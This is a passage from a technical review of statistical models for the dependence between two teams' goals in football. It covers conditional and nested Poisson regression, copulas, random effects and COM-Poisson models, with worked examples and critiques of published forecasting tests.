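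But one of these figures measures the prediction of away goals and the other measures the prediction of home goals. Subtracting each from the joint score gives a close approximation of the score for the first step.

| | Home goals first | Away goals first |
|---|---|---|
| Home goals | −1830.3 | −1817.2 |
| Away goals | −1721.8 | −1734.8 |
| Both | −3552.1 | −3552.0 |

Away goals are easier to predict whichever team's goals are modelled first, because there are fewer of them and they vary less. Two Poisson distributions with means of 1.57 and 1.36 would alone produce a gap of about 98 points over 1,140 matches, close to the 95 that Nolan and colleagues found. The choice of order depends on how much each count helps to predict the other. Knowing the home goals improves the prediction score for away goals by 13.0, and knowing the away goals improves the prediction score for home goals by 13.1.

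The joint scores are close because the two orders give nearly the same matrix when φ is small. Both have the same covariance, λμ(e^φ − 1). With φ = −0.1, modelling away goals first in the worked match changes the probability of 0-0 from 0.0499 to 0.0501 and that of 1-1 from 0.1153 to 0.1157. A thousand matches are too few to distinguish such forecasts.

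## Which team's goals come first: home side, stronger side or both in turn

In the Premier League, putting home or away goals first gave almost the same forecasts, because the dependence was weak and home and away teams had similar expected goals on average. The order matters more when the dependence is strong or one team is much better than the other.

Either order can describe any joint distribution. The difference comes from assuming that the second distribution is Poisson. With home goals first, the conditional Poisson model gives the score i-j the probability

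e^(−λ) × λ^i / i! × m^j × e^(φij) / j! × e^(−m e^(φi))

To see what this implies for home goals given away goals, fix j and keep only the parts that contain i:

(λe^(φj))^i / i! × e^(−m e^(φi))

The first part has the shape of a Poisson distribution with mean λe^(φj). Unless φ is zero, the second part also changes with i, so the product isn't Poisson. A forecaster who starts with away goals and makes home goals Poisson given away goals is therefore using a different model.

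Suppose the home team's expected goals are 3, the away team's are 0.5, and φ is −0.3. This dependence is much stronger than the Premier League estimate of −0.107, but it makes the difference between the two orders easy to see. Both orders use the mean-based form here, so the expected goals stay at 3 and 0.5.

| Score | Independent | Home goals first | Away goals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
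| 1-0 | 0.091 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| 0-1 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| 1-1 | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.061 |
| 3-0 | 0.136 | 0.144 | 0.132 |

The covariance is −0.39 in both orders, but a 0-1 upset is a third more likely with away goals first. The order also determines which team's goals are overdispersed. Putting a team's goals second raises their variance from 3 to 3.31 for the home team and from 0.5 to 0.56 for the away team.

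Most World Cup matches have no home team, so the forecaster needs another rule for choosing whose goals to model first. The rule must not depend on the order in which the fixture list names the teams, because Brazil against Spain would then get a different forecast from Spain against Brazil.

### Stronger team first

In *On Elo Based Prediction Models for the FIFA Worldcup 2018*, Gilch and Müller (2018) use a method they call nested Poisson regression, which models the goals of the team with the higher Elo rating first. They argue that the better team usually dictates the weaker team's tactics, so its goals should influence the weaker team's.

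The model uses two Poisson regressions for each team, one for goals scored and one for goals conceded. The only predictor in both is the opponent's Elo rating. The stronger team's expected goals are the average of what it usually scores against opponents with the weaker team's rating and what the weaker team usually concedes to opponents with the stronger team's rating.

A third regression gives the weaker team's rate:

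log(rate) = γ0 + γ1 × (stronger team's Elo rating) + γ2 × (stronger team's goals)

The program simulates a match as in the conditional Poisson model, but draws the stronger team's goals first. The coefficient γ2 has the same role as φ, but each national team has its own value.

The order of the teams affects the simulation more than the fitting. Gilch (2019) applied the same method to African teams in *Prediction Model for the Africa Cup of Nations 2019*. For the leading teams whose figures he lists, the third regression seems to use the same matches as the regression for goals scored, including those in which the team was the favourite. So γ2 describes how a team's goals vary with its opponents' goals in general, not just when it is the weaker side.

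The order of the teams can also reverse during a tournament, because Gilch updates the Elo ratings after each simulated match. Before the 2022 World Cup, France had 2005 points and Denmark 1971. A one-goal Danish win over France would have raised Denmark's rating and lowered France's by about 33 points each, putting Denmark ahead. In any later match between them, the program would draw Denmark's goals first and use a French coefficient for the dependence instead of a Danish one.

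### France against Denmark

Gilch (2022), in *Nested Zero Inflated Generalized Poisson Regression for FIFA World Cup 2022*, kept the nested order but replaced the Poisson distribution with a more flexible one. With probability ω, a team fails to score regardless of its rate. Otherwise, its goals follow a generalised Poisson distribution, which has an extra dispersion parameter d. If r is the rate, the mean and variance are

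mean = (1 − ω) × r

variance = (1 − ω) × r × (d² + ωr)

With ω = 0 and d = 1, this is the ordinary Poisson distribution. Gilch's formula keeps d above 1, so d can only increase the variance.

The 2022 model also includes home advantage and weights past matches. A match from three years ago counts half as much as one played today, and a World Cup match counts four times as much as a friendly.

Gilch's example is the group match between France and Denmark in Qatar. The regression for French goals gives a rate of 1.444 against a team with Denmark's rating, and the regression for goals conceded by Denmark gives 1.129 against a team with France's rating. The average of the two rates is 1.287. The probability of an extra zero for France is 0.0085, which lowers its expected goals to 1.276.

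If France scores g goals, Denmark's rate is

e^(3.118465 − 0.00139322 × 2005 − 0.03989 × g)

This gives Denmark a scoring rate of 1.38 if France doesn't score, 1.33 if it scores once and 1.28 if it scores twice. Each French goal lowers the rate by about 4%. Denmark's extra-zero probability is 0.050, so its expected goals are 5% below these rates, at 1.31, 1.26 and 1.21.

The probability that France fails to score is 0.282. If France fails to score, the probability that Denmark also fails to score is 0.288, so the probability of a goalless draw is 0.282 × 0.288 = 0.081. Adding the probabilities of the other level scores gives a draw probability of 0.257.

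Setting the coefficient on French goals to zero, while keeping Denmark's overall mean the same, isolates the effect of the dependence. The probability of 0-0 would then be 0.086 and that of a draw 0.265. With two ordinary independent Poisson distributions with the same means, the probability of 0-0 would be 0.080. The extra zeros therefore make a goalless draw more likely, but the negative dependence reverses most of the increase.

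The dispersion parameter has almost no effect in this match, at 1.000005 for France and 1.0006 for Denmark. Gilch and Müller had already found it to be close to 1 for the most important teams and left it out of their earlier model because it brought no gain.

For the extra zeros, the 2022 paper's general formula is γ/(1 + γ), where γ is the estimated coefficient. With France's coefficient of −4.06, that gives 1.33, which can't be a probability. This example correctly uses e^γ/(1 + e^γ), which is the formula needed to program the model.

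### Does a big lead relax the defence?

Gilch and Müller justify the dependence by arguing that the stronger team's concentration varies with how many goals it has scored. If it scores five, its defence relaxes because victory is safe, and the weaker team is more likely to get one or two. If it scores only once, it concentrates on protecting its lead, and the weaker team gets one at most. If they are right, the weaker team's scoring rate should rise with the stronger team's goals, so γ2 should be positive.

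Denmark's coefficient is negative. *UEFA EURO 2020 Forecast via Nested Zero-Inflated Generalized Poisson Regression* (Gilch, 2021) gives the example of a match between Germany and France in Munich, where Germany's coefficient is also negative. In the Africa Cup paper, Ivory Coast's coefficient against Senegal is positive. The table gives the weaker team's rate in each example.

| Stronger team's goals | Ivory Coast v Senegal | Germany v France | Denmark v France |
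|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.69 | 1.38 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 2.30 | 1.08 | 1.13 |

Germany's scoring rate is over a third lower after five French goals than after none. Ivory Coast's scoring rate doubles after five Senegalese goals. It seems unlikely that opponents relax against Ivory Coast but do the opposite against Germany and Denmark.

Most of the differences between teams could be due to chance. For five leading African teams, Gilch lists the deviance, which measures how poorly a regression fits the data, both with the opponent's rating as the only predictor and with the opponent's goals added.

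| Team | Rating only | Rating and opponent's goals | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 26.34 | 24.8 | 1.5 |
| Nigeria | 66.39 | 62.1 | 4.3 |
| Egypt | 38.15 | 37.98 | 0.2 |
| Ivory Coast | 46.8 | 45.45 | 1.4 |
| South Africa | 10.49 | 10.36 | 0.1 |

If the opponent's goals had no effect, the improvement for any one team would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. Only Nigeria's does, and only slightly. The five improvements add up to 7.5, and chance alone would produce a total at least that large nearly 20% of the time. A single coefficient shared by all teams, or separate coefficients pulled towards a common average, would be less noisy.

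The negative coefficients may also come from changes in a team's own strength, because the third regression includes the opponent's rating but not the team's own. If Denmark's strength varied from year to year, mixing those years could make its coefficient negative, as mixing unequal clubs can make φ negative in the Premier League.

### Tests on past tournaments

Gilch and Müller tested their method by simulating the 2010 and 2014 World Cups 100,000 times each and comparing the forecasts with how far each team got. They used a version of the RPS with six ordered outcomes, from going out in the group stage to winning the cup, and added up the scores for all the teams. Lower scores are better. Gilch later ran similar tests on other tournaments.

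| Tournament | Independent | Bivariate Poisson | Nested | Nested, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Cup 2010 | 5.05 | 4.99 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| World Cup 2014 | 5.48 | 5.52 | 5.42 | 5.06 |
| EURO 2016 | 5.98 | 5.97 | 5.36 | 5.28 |
| World Cup 2018 | 5.51 | 5.51 | – | 5.54 |
| EURO 2020 | 5.19 | 5.07 | – | 5.06 |

The plain nested model did better than the independent model in all three tournaments for which there is a score. The 2022 version did better than the independent model in four of five comparisons and worse in the fifth, the 2018 World Cup. Gilch attributes that worse result largely to Germany, who went out in the group stage after winning all ten qualifiers.

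Some of the rankings change under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the six probabilities and ignores their order. The bivariate Poisson model beat the 2022 version at EURO 2020, by 14.36 to 14.54, and at the 2018 World Cup, by 18.00 to 18.51. The 2022 version also did slightly worse than the plain nested model at the 2010 World Cup, with 17.79 against 17.51.

Although these totals cover many teams, a few teams account for most of the gains. At the 2014 World Cup, the independent model gave Spain a 21.8% chance of winning and the nested model gave it 16.7%, but Spain went out in the group stage. When the RPS formula is applied to each model's probabilities for every stage, Spain contributes 0.291 to the independent model's total and 0.242 to the nested model's. The difference of 0.049 is most of the nested model's overall advantage of 0.06.

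In 2010, Spain won the World Cup and Uruguay reached the semi-final. The nested model had given both teams better chances, and they account for about 0.09 of its 0.12 advantage. Because so few teams made the difference, the nested model could easily have lost both tests if a few matches had gone the other way.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2018. In a forecast finished before the tournament, Gilch and Müller's nested model gave Germany a 30.5% chance of the title, against 26.0% in the independent model, and gave the eventual winners, France, 3.4% instead of 5.3%. On these two teams alone, the nested model did worse by about 0.06, as much as its whole advantage in 2014.

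Even a reliable gain would not show that dependence had caused it, because the nested model also calculates the weaker team's rate differently. The independent model averages what that team usually scores and what its opponent usually concedes. The nested model leaves out what the opponent concedes, so Denmark's rate depends directly on France's Elo rating but not on France's defensive record. The two models would therefore give different forecasts even if every γ2 were zero. A fairer test would compare the nested model with the same model refitted without the stronger team's goals.

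The 2022 version made even more changes at once, with an allowance for extra zeros, a home-advantage term, match weights and a wider choice of matches. At the 2014 World Cup, its RPS was 0.36 better than the plain nested model's, six times the improvement that nesting had brought over the independent model. Any of these changes could have contributed. For the 2010 and 2014 World Cups, the scores Gilch gives for the independent and bivariate models are identical to those in the 2018 paper, which came from unweighted matches on neutral ground, so the comparison is probably between models fitted to different data.

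Gilch and Müller acknowledge that their models are rather sensitive to the choice of matches. They used matches from 2000 onwards for the 2010 World Cup and from 2002 onwards for 2014, because their usual eight-year window did not give satisfactory estimates. For Slovenia's nested regression, they kept only matches against other participants.

Gilch and Müller know of no way to validate the nested model except on historical data. These data contain many more matches than tournaments, and the model assigns a probability to every score, so one could compare its log scores with and without γ2 over hundreds of international matches. This would test the dependence much more directly than checking how far 32 teams got in a tournament.

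### Both orders in turn: the Mar-Co model

Petretta and colleagues avoid choosing an order by averaging the two. In the earlier example with expected goals of 3 and 0.5, this would mean taking the midpoint of the last two columns, so a 0-1 score would have a probability of 0.021. The name Mar-Co stands for marginal and conditional, the two kinds of distribution that the model combines:

P(X = i, Y = j) = ½ × P(X = i) × P(Y = j given X = i) + ½ × P(Y = j) × P(X = i given Y = j)

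The first model treats home goals as Poisson and makes the away team's scoring rate depend on them. The second does the reverse. Because the models are separate, the first model's probability of i home goals, P(X = i), is not the total probability of i home goals in the second.

In both halves, the second team's rate contains the factor

e^(θ3 × g(opponent's goals))

where g is a transformation of the opponent's score that grows roughly like x log x when the score x is high. If θ3 is zero, the goals are independent. If it is negative, each team tends to score less when the other scores more. The dependence covers every score, as *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* notes, whereas the Dixon–Coles adjustment covers only four.

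Simulation takes little more computation than in the conditional Poisson model. The program picks the order at random, with equal probability, then draws the first team's goals and the other's given those. This random choice only averages over the two orders, and the model does not assume that the home team sets the pattern in half of all real matches. Fitting is harder because the likelihood of each match is a sum of two products, so it no longer splits into two separate Poisson regressions.

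Only Germany's θ3 was clearly different from zero (England's was −0.013), so in most of the five leagues the model's forecasts could not differ much from those of simpler models.

Petretta and colleagues compared it with the Dixon–Coles model for several types of bet, using a reshuffling test to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. The p-value was 14% for bets on a home win, draw or away win, which is weak evidence of an advantage, and about 2% for bets on more or fewer than 2.5 goals.

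One would expect a difference there, because with fixed means the Dixon–Coles adjustment cannot change the probability of more than 2.5 goals. But the Mar-Co model changes it very little. In the worked match, a φ of −0.1 raised this probability by 0.012, so England's estimate, equivalent to a φ of about −0.02, would raise it by only about 0.002. Such a small change is unlikely to have produced a noticeable gain in England. The advantage may have come mainly from German matches, from slightly different estimates of the teams' strengths, or from chance. Another type of bet had a p-value of over 40%, and three independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 2% or less by chance about 6% of the time.

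*Modelling dependence in football match outcomes* (Petretta, Schiavon and Diquigiovanni, 2025), the published version, reports practical gains in several betting scenarios. The p-values from the 2022 version convincingly support a gain in only one of these scenarios.

### Are the Mar-Co model's moments infinite?

The 2022 version also contains the surprising claim that the model's moments are not finite. The k-th moment is the average of the k-th power of the number of goals a team scores. An infinite first moment would therefore mean that the expected number of goals is infinite, and an infinite second moment would mean that the model has no finite variance.

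In the half that starts with home goals, a very high home score can give the away team an enormous rate if θ3 is positive. The moments are finite if high home scores become rare faster than the away rate grows. For a large number of home goals i, the Poisson probability of i shrinks roughly like

(eλ/i)^i

and the k-th power of the away team's rate grows roughly like

i^(kθ3 × i)

Their product behaves like (eλ)^i × i^(−(1 − kθ3) × i). The sum over all home scores converges if kθ3 is less than 1, because the power of i then shrinks fast enough, and diverges if kθ3 is more than 1. The same argument applies to the half that starts with away goals.

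The claim therefore holds only for sufficiently high moments, and only when θ3 is positive. The mean is finite if θ3 is below 1, and the variance is finite if θ3 is below 0.5. When θ3 is negative, as in England and Germany, every moment is finite. At 0.015, the top of England's confidence interval, the first 66 moments are still finite. The expected goals, variances and correlations that forecasters use are well defined at such values.

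The conditional Poisson model has no such limit. All its moments are finite for any φ, because its rate is multiplied by e^φ for each goal, and i! eventually outgrows any fixed number raised to the power i.

### Poisson in both directions

A different way to treat the teams equally is to require both conditional distributions to be Poisson. Arnold and Ghosh (2023), in *On classical and Bayesian inference for bivariate Poisson conditionals distributions*, study the resulting model, which others had introduced decades earlier. In the notation used here, home goals given j away goals are Poisson with mean a × e^(φj), and away goals given i home goals are Poisson with mean b × e^(φi). The only joint distribution that satisfies both conditions is

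P(X = i, Y = j) = K × a^i × b^j × e^(φij) / (i! j!)

where K makes the probabilities add up to one. Apart from the names of the constants, this is the formula for the conditional Poisson model without its last factor, e^(−m e^(φi)), which was what stopped the reverse distribution from being Poisson.

The price is that K has no simple formula. Adding up over all away scores first leaves

1/K = Σ a^i / i! × e^(b e^(φi))

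with the sum over all home scores i. If φ is negative or zero, the last factor never exceeds e^b and the sum converges. If φ is positive, that factor is an exponential of an exponential and eventually outgrows i!, so the sum is infinite and no such distribution exists. The correlation can therefore be negative or zero but never positive. This is the reverse of the restriction on the bivariate Poisson model.

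A forecaster might not notice the problem when running the model. With the means of the worked match and φ = 0.1, the terms of the sum are tiny by 14 goals and grow again only at much higher scores. Cutting the matrix off at 14 goals and rescaling it would therefore give sensible-looking probabilities. These could be useful, but they would depend on the cut-off and would not approximate any full distribution.

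The two marginal distributions are Poisson only if φ is zero, and a and b are not the expected goals. They are what each team can expect if the other fails to score. The forecaster has to find the a and b that give the desired λ and μ in each fixture. For weak dependence, the conditional Poisson model supplies a good shortcut:

a = λ × e^(−μ(e^φ − 1))

b = μ × e^(−λ(e^φ − 1))

In the worked match with φ = −0.1, these give a = 1.79 and b = 1.40, with means of 1.600 and 1.200, almost exactly as intended. The probability of 0-0 is K, which is 0.051, compared with 0.050 in the conditional Poisson model with either order. The probability of a draw is 0.229, the same as with home goals first. The main difference is that both teams' goals are now overdispersed, with variances of 1.63 and 1.22, so the model treats the two teams alike.

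When the dependence is this weak, the symmetric model hardly changes the forecast, and it is slower to fit because the program must compute K for every fixture. Simulation is still easy if the program builds the score matrix and then draws a score from it.

Arnold and Ghosh's simulations also show that small samples give imprecise estimates of dependence. They generated artificial data with e^φ = 0.35, which is far stronger dependence than anyone has found in football. With 50 pairs of counts, their standard confidence intervals for e^φ were 2.36 wide on average, though the parameter can only lie between 0 and 1. With 100 pairs, the average width was still 0.58. In the worked match, φ = −0.1 means e^φ = 0.90, so samples this small would provide almost no evidence about whether the two teams' goals are dependent.

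## Copulas and shared random effects

The bivariate Poisson model requires Poisson marginals, and the conditional Poisson model makes one team's goals overdispersed whenever the dependence parameter φ is not zero. A copula, like the Sarmanov form, lets the forecaster choose the two marginal distributions first and then add the dependence. Random effects instead make the two scoring rates vary from match to match in a linked way. Both methods allow positive or negative dependence and can handle overdispersion, but they lack some of the earlier models' simple formulas.

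### How a copula fills the score matrix

A copula works with cumulative probabilities. Let F(i) be the probability that the home team scores at most i goals, and G(j) the probability that the away team scores at most j. The copula C turns these two numbers into the probability that both happen:

P(X ≤ i and Y ≤ j) = C(F(i), G(j))

A copula C(u, v) is the joint cumulative distribution function of two variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. By Sklar's theorem, every joint distribution of the two teams' goals can be written as a copula applied to the cumulative distribution functions of the home and away goals. If C(u, v) = uv, the goals are independent.

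The score matrix needs the probability of exactly i and j goals. Boshnakov, Kharrat and McHale (2016), in *A Bivariate Weibull Count Model for Forecasting Association Football Scores*, compute it from four values of the copula:

P(X = i, Y = j) = C(F(i), G(j)) − C(F(i−1), G(j)) − C(F(i), G(j−1)) + C(F(i−1), G(j−1))

The first value covers every score in which the home team has at most i goals and the away team at most j. The next two remove the scores in which the home team has fewer than i goals or the away team fewer than j, and the last adds back the scores removed twice.

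They tried two copulas on Premier League results, and the Frank copula fitted better:

C(u, v) = −(1/κ) × ln[1 − w(u) × w(v) / w(1)]

where w(t) stands for 1 − e^(−κt). A positive κ gives positive dependence and a negative κ gives negative dependence. As κ approaches zero, the formula approaches uv.

In the worked match, F(0) = 0.2019 and G(0) = 0.3012. For 0-0, only the first of the four values is not zero. With κ = −1,

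P(0-0) = ln[1 + (e^(0.2019) − 1)(e^(0.3012) − 1) / (e − 1)] = ln[1 + 0.2237 × 0.3515 / 1.7183] = 0.045

compared with 0.061 under independence. For 1-1, the four values give 0.320 − 0.115 − 0.132 + 0.045 = 0.118, almost the same as before. The probability of a draw falls from 0.247 to 0.223, while a 3-0 win becomes 25% more likely. The correlation is −0.14. Each team's goals are still exactly Poisson, with means of 1.6 and 1.2.

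### What goes wrong with counts

For continuous quantities such as height and weight, the joint distribution determines the copula completely. Goals are whole numbers, so the score matrix depends on the copula only at the points (F(i), G(j)), and many different copulas can agree there. In a league where no team scores more than once, only one point matters. If the two teams fail to score with probabilities 0.40 and 0.50, and both fail with probability 0.24, then C(0.40, 0.50) must be 0.24. A Frank copula with κ = 1.36 and a Clayton copula with parameter 0.37 both have this value, so they give identical forecasts even though they differ elsewhere.

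van der Wurp, Groll and colleagues (2019), in *Generalised Joint Regression for Count Data*, acknowledge the problem but do not think it matters much in regression. One reason for optimism is that fixtures with different expected goals test the copula at different points. When dependence is weak, however, the families remain hard to tell apart.

In their own simulations, the AIC often picked the wrong copula family. They measured dependence by Kendall's τ, which is the probability that, of two observations, the one with more home goals also has more away goals, minus the probability that it has fewer. With τ = 0.1 and 250 observations, the AIC picked the right family in only 214 of 500 simulated data sets. When the data came from a Gumbel copula, it picked the similar Joe copula almost twice as often as the Gumbel. Even with τ = 0.7, far stronger than any dependence in football, it was right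 in only 334 of 500.

The copula's parameter κ is not a correlation either, because the correlation it produces also depends on how many goals each team is expected to score. A κ of −1 gives a correlation of −0.14 in the worked match, −0.13 if the teams are expected to score 3 and 0.5 goals, and −0.08 if the weaker team is expected to score only 0.1. These differences are small for most league fixtures but matter for the most uneven internationals.

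Converting κ to Kendall's τ helps to compare copula families. The usual conversion, which assumes no ties, gives τ = −0.11 for κ = −1. But two replays of the worked match would often have the same number of home goals, and if such ties count as zero, the τ of the actual goals is about −0.09.

The Frank copula cannot give goal counts every correlation from −1 to 1, although Boshnakov and colleagues say it can. With the means of the worked match, no joint distribution of two Poisson counts has a correlation below about −0.80. This limit has no practical importance.

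### Dependence that varies with the mismatch

McHale and Scarf used copulas in 2007 to model the two teams' shots in Premier League matches. They could not use the bivariate Poisson model because the two teams' shots were negatively dependent. They used passes and tackles to explain the number of shots. More passes and crosses were associated with more shots, but these counts, like the number of fouls, are unknown before kick-off.

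McHale and Scarf found negative dependence in uneven international matches using a 2011 model in which the copula's parameter is a linear function of the difference between the two teams' rankings.

Such a model mainly changes the forecasts for one-sided matches. Suppose the favourites are expected to score 3 goals and their opponents 0.5. With a Frank copula, moving κ from 0 to −1 raises the underdogs' probability of winning from 0.037 to 0.048 and the probability of a draw from 0.096 to 0.101. Negative dependence increases the variance of the goal difference without changing its mean, which makes an upset more likely. In an even match, the same change would mostly make draws rarer.

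Whether this improves forecasts is less clear. McHale and Scarf say only that their models may forecast better than those with independent marginals.

### Weibull waiting times

Poisson goals imply that a team's chance of scoring in the next minute does not depend on how long it has waited since its last goal. Boshnakov and colleagues relax this assumption by giving the waiting times a Weibull distribution. After a wait of t, as a fraction of the match, the scoring rate is

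r × c × t^(c−1)

where r sets the general level and c is the shape. If c is 1, the rate is constant and the goals are Poisson. If c is above 1, the rate rises during the wait, which spaces the goals more evenly and makes their variance smaller than their mean. If c is below 1, goals come in clusters and are overdispersed. The probability of each number of goals is an infinite series, but 50 terms are enough for scores up to 10.

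The shape parameter c was 0.85 when fitted to away goals from five Premier League seasons without accounting for the teams, which suggests overdispersion. In the full model, which includes attack and defence strengths and covers slightly different seasons, c was 0.98 for away goals (standard error 0.05) and 1.05 for home goals (standard error 0.04). Neither of these two estimates differs clearly from the Poisson value of 1.

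The full model joins the two counts with a Frank copula. The estimate of κ is −0.456 (standard error 0.196). With the worked match's Poisson marginals, this copula lowers the probability of 0-0 from 0.061 to 0.053 and the probability of a draw from 0.247 to 0.236. It has about the same effect on the covariance as a conditional Poisson model in which each home goal cuts the away team's expected goals by 5%.

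Boshnakov and colleagues compared four models, with and without the Weibull waiting times and the copula. They also simulated bets on 1,020 matches, forecasting each match from earlier results only. They bet only when the expected profit exceeded 3.8% and staked more when the forecast implied a larger advantage over the bookmaker. The table shows the profit as a share of the money staked.

| Model | AIC | Home/draw/away bets | Over/under 2.5 goals |
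|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Poisson | 6,650.0 | 11.9% | 8.8% |
| Poisson with copula | 6,638.2 | 12.1% | 9.0% |
| Independent Weibull | 6,644.0 | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| Weibull with copula | 6,628.0 | 21.2% | 15.5% |

The copula improves the AIC by 12 to 16 points, but an estimate 2.3 standard errors from zero should improve it by only about 3. The gain from the Weibull shapes is also much larger than their estimates suggest, so the table and the estimates may come from different fits.

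The betting results are even harder to interpret. Adding the copula to the Poisson model raised the profit by only 0.2 percentage points in each market. Adding it to the Weibull model raised the profit by 8.0 and 6.6 points, although a Weibull model with shape parameters so close to 1 should give nearly the same forecasts as the Poisson. In the market for home wins, draws and away wins, the Weibull model with the copula won 51% of its bets, while the other three models won 42% or 43%. Chance seems a more likely explanation than a large benefit that appears only when the Weibull model and the copula are combined. A bootstrap interval for the best model's profit stayed above zero, but this does not test whether that model was better than the others, which also made money.

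### Joint regression: World Cups and leagues

van der Wurp and colleagues wrote software that estimates both teams' expected goals and the copula's parameter together. They applied it to the 320 matches of the World Cups from 2002 to 2018, with 18 variables for each team, such as its ranking, its average age and the odds on its winning the tournament. At a World Cup it is arbitrary which team comes first, so they added a penalty that forces each variable to have the same effect for both teams. The penalty clearly improved the predictions.

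The dependence was weak and positive, the opposite of the Premier League result. The Frank copula estimate was 0.904, equivalent to τ = 0.10, which would raise the probability of 0-0 in the worked match to 0.077. With 320 matches, the standard error should be around 0.36, so the estimate is not negligible, but it would be more convincing if other tournaments showed the same dependence.

Van der Wurp and colleagues tested the forecasts by predicting each of five World Cups from the other four. The copulas improved the forecasts slightly or not at all compared with assuming independence. The best copula depended on the measure. A Student's t copula had the best RPS but the worst average rank over five measures. The Frank copula tied for the best average rank, while the Plackett copula, which had the best AIC, came 17th of 19.

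They also report large profits from simulated bets on the 2018 tournament, but warn that a few matches can decide such results. South Korea's win over Germany, for example, had average odds of 19.52.

A larger test used data from seven European leagues from 2010 to 2020. In *Using (Copula) Regression and Machine Learning to Model and Predict Football Results*, van der Wurp and Groll forecast over 11,000 matches, refitting the models after each round. The average RPS was 0.1938 for the simplest independent Poisson model and 0.1937 for the same model with a Frank copula.

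Copula models with penalties that simplified the formulas for expected goals had the lowest RPS, 0.1935. The penalties probably explain this result, because the estimated dependence was practically zero in the models of this kind for which van der Wurp and Groll report coefficients. All the models also used bookmakers' odds, which may leave little room for other refinements to improve the forecasts.

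Simulated bets using an unpenalised model with a Frank copula lost 2.5% of the money staked, while those using the equivalent model with independent goals lost 4.3%. With roughly 9,000 bets for each model, chance could easily produce that gap. Bets using the models with the lowest RPS lost 9% to 10%, so the betting results are a poor guide to which forecasts were best.

### Hidden effects on the two scoring rates

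Dependence can also come from unobserved features of a match that affect both teams. Suppose these features multiply the home team's expected goals by e^(b1) and the away team's by e^(b2). Each match has its own random effects, b1 and b2, which follow a joint normal distribution with variances d1 and d2 and covariance d12. Given b1 and b2, the two teams' goals are independent Poisson counts.

If b1 and b2 are equal, some matches are simply more open than others and the dependence is positive. If they have opposite signs, one team's good day is the other's bad day and the dependence is negative. When λ and μ stand for the expected goals averaged over the effects, the law of total covariance gives

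Cov(X, Y) = λμ(e^(d12) − 1)

Var(X) = λ + λ²(e^(d1) − 1)

The covariance has the same form as in the conditional Poisson model, with d12 in place of φ. However, |d12| cannot exceed √(d1 × d2), so dependence always comes with overdispersion in both teams' goals.

Like this model, Baio and Blangiardo's hierarchical model of 2010 contains random effects, but they are the teams' attack and defence strengths, which stay the same from match to match. The two teams' goals are independent once these strengths are known, so they would be uncorrelated across replays of the same fixture. The strengths produce only the across-match correlation. CRAN's *Fitting football models and visualizing predictions with the footBayes package*, a guide to software for Bayesian football models, describes this conditional independence as a main concern about the double Poisson model.

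A cell of the score matrix no longer has a simple formula, because the program must average over all possible values of b1 and b2. Simulation is still easy, since the program only has to draw the two effects and then the two teams' goals. The table compares the worked match under several models. In the last column, b1 and b2 both have variance 0.1 and are exactly opposite, which gives the same covariance as φ = −0.1.

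| | Independent | Conditional, φ = −0.1 | Frank copula, κ = −1 | Opposite hidden effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.062 |
| 1-0 | 0.097 | 0.091 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| 1-1 | 0.117 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.108 |
| 3-0 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.047 |
| Draw | 0.247 | 0.229 | 0.223 | 0.227 |
| Correlation | 0 | −0.13 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

The conditional model and the copula make goalless draws rarer, but the hidden effects do not. They add variation to each scoring rate, which makes each team more likely to fail to score and offsets the effect of the negative correlation. The number of goalless draws can therefore be normal, or higher if the effects vary more.

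Opposite effects of this size are implausible because they would give the expected goal difference a variance of 0.79 between replays of the same fixture, whereas Heuer and colleagues estimated the variance due to form on the day in the Bundesliga at −0.04 ± 0.06. Even a variance of 0.08, two standard errors above that estimate, would allow a correlation of only about −0.01 in the worked match. An effect that is the same for both teams also has little support, since Groll and Abedieh's estimate for European Championship matches was practically zero. Neither result rules out dependence that arises during a match as teams react to the score.

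### COM-Poisson models

The Conway–Maxwell–Poisson, or COM-Poisson, distribution allows the variance to be larger or smaller than the mean. It raises the factorial in the Poisson formula to a power ν:

P(X = i) = a^i / [(i!)^ν × Z]

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With ν = 1 this is the Poisson distribution. A lower ν gives overdispersion, and a higher one gives underdispersion.

Piancastelli, Friel and colleagues (2021), in *Multivariate Conway-Maxwell-Poisson Distribution*, joined two Conway-Maxwell-Poisson marginals with the Sarmanov form and fitted the model to 1,140 Premier League matches from 2018–19 to 2020–21. The raw correlation was −0.162, and both teams' goals were overdispersed. The model reproduced both features, with the dispersion parameter ν estimated at 0.82 for home goals and 0.76 for away goals. The dependence parameter δ was estimated at −1.77, with a 99%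 interval from −2.47 to −0.74. It cannot be interpreted alone because its effect depends on another parameter, which controls how quickly the adjustment changes with each goal. At the estimated values, the correlation is about −0.13.

The model includes home advantage and the absence of crowds during the pandemic, but not the teams' strengths. Mixing unequal teams would produce both overdispersion and negative correlation. The variance of each team's goals exceeded the mean by 0.20. If the goals in every fixture were independent Poisson counts, differences between fixtures would account for all of this excess, and the covariance between the two teams' goals could be no lower than −0.20. The observed covariance was −0.25, but each excess has a standard error of about 0.06, so the mix of teams could still explain both the overdispersion and the negative correlation.

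Piancastelli and colleagues compared four models by leave-one-out cross-validation, on a scale where lower is better. Their chosen model scored 6,917, and the same model with Poisson marginals scored 6,938. They considered this difference too small, relative to its uncertainty, to choose between the two. All four models included dependence, so the comparison could not show whether including it improves prediction.

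In Piancastelli and colleagues' model, the home coefficient corresponds to a 25% increase in the parameter a when crowds are present. They interpret this as a 25% increase in average goals, but a is not the mean. At the estimated values, the mean is about 1.54 goals at home and 1.26 away, an increase of 21%.

Fitting was slow because Z has no simple formula, so the program estimated it by simulation, using about 170,000 auxiliary draws. This seems avoidable for football, since the terms beyond 15 goals are negligible and a short sum would be accurate enough.

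Florez, Guindani and Vannucci (2024), in *Bayesian Bivariate Conway-Maxwell-Poisson Regression Model for Correlated Count Data in Sports*, criticise those parameters as hard to interpret. They use a different version of the distribution, with a centre m in place of a:

P(X = i) = (m^i / i!)^ν / Z

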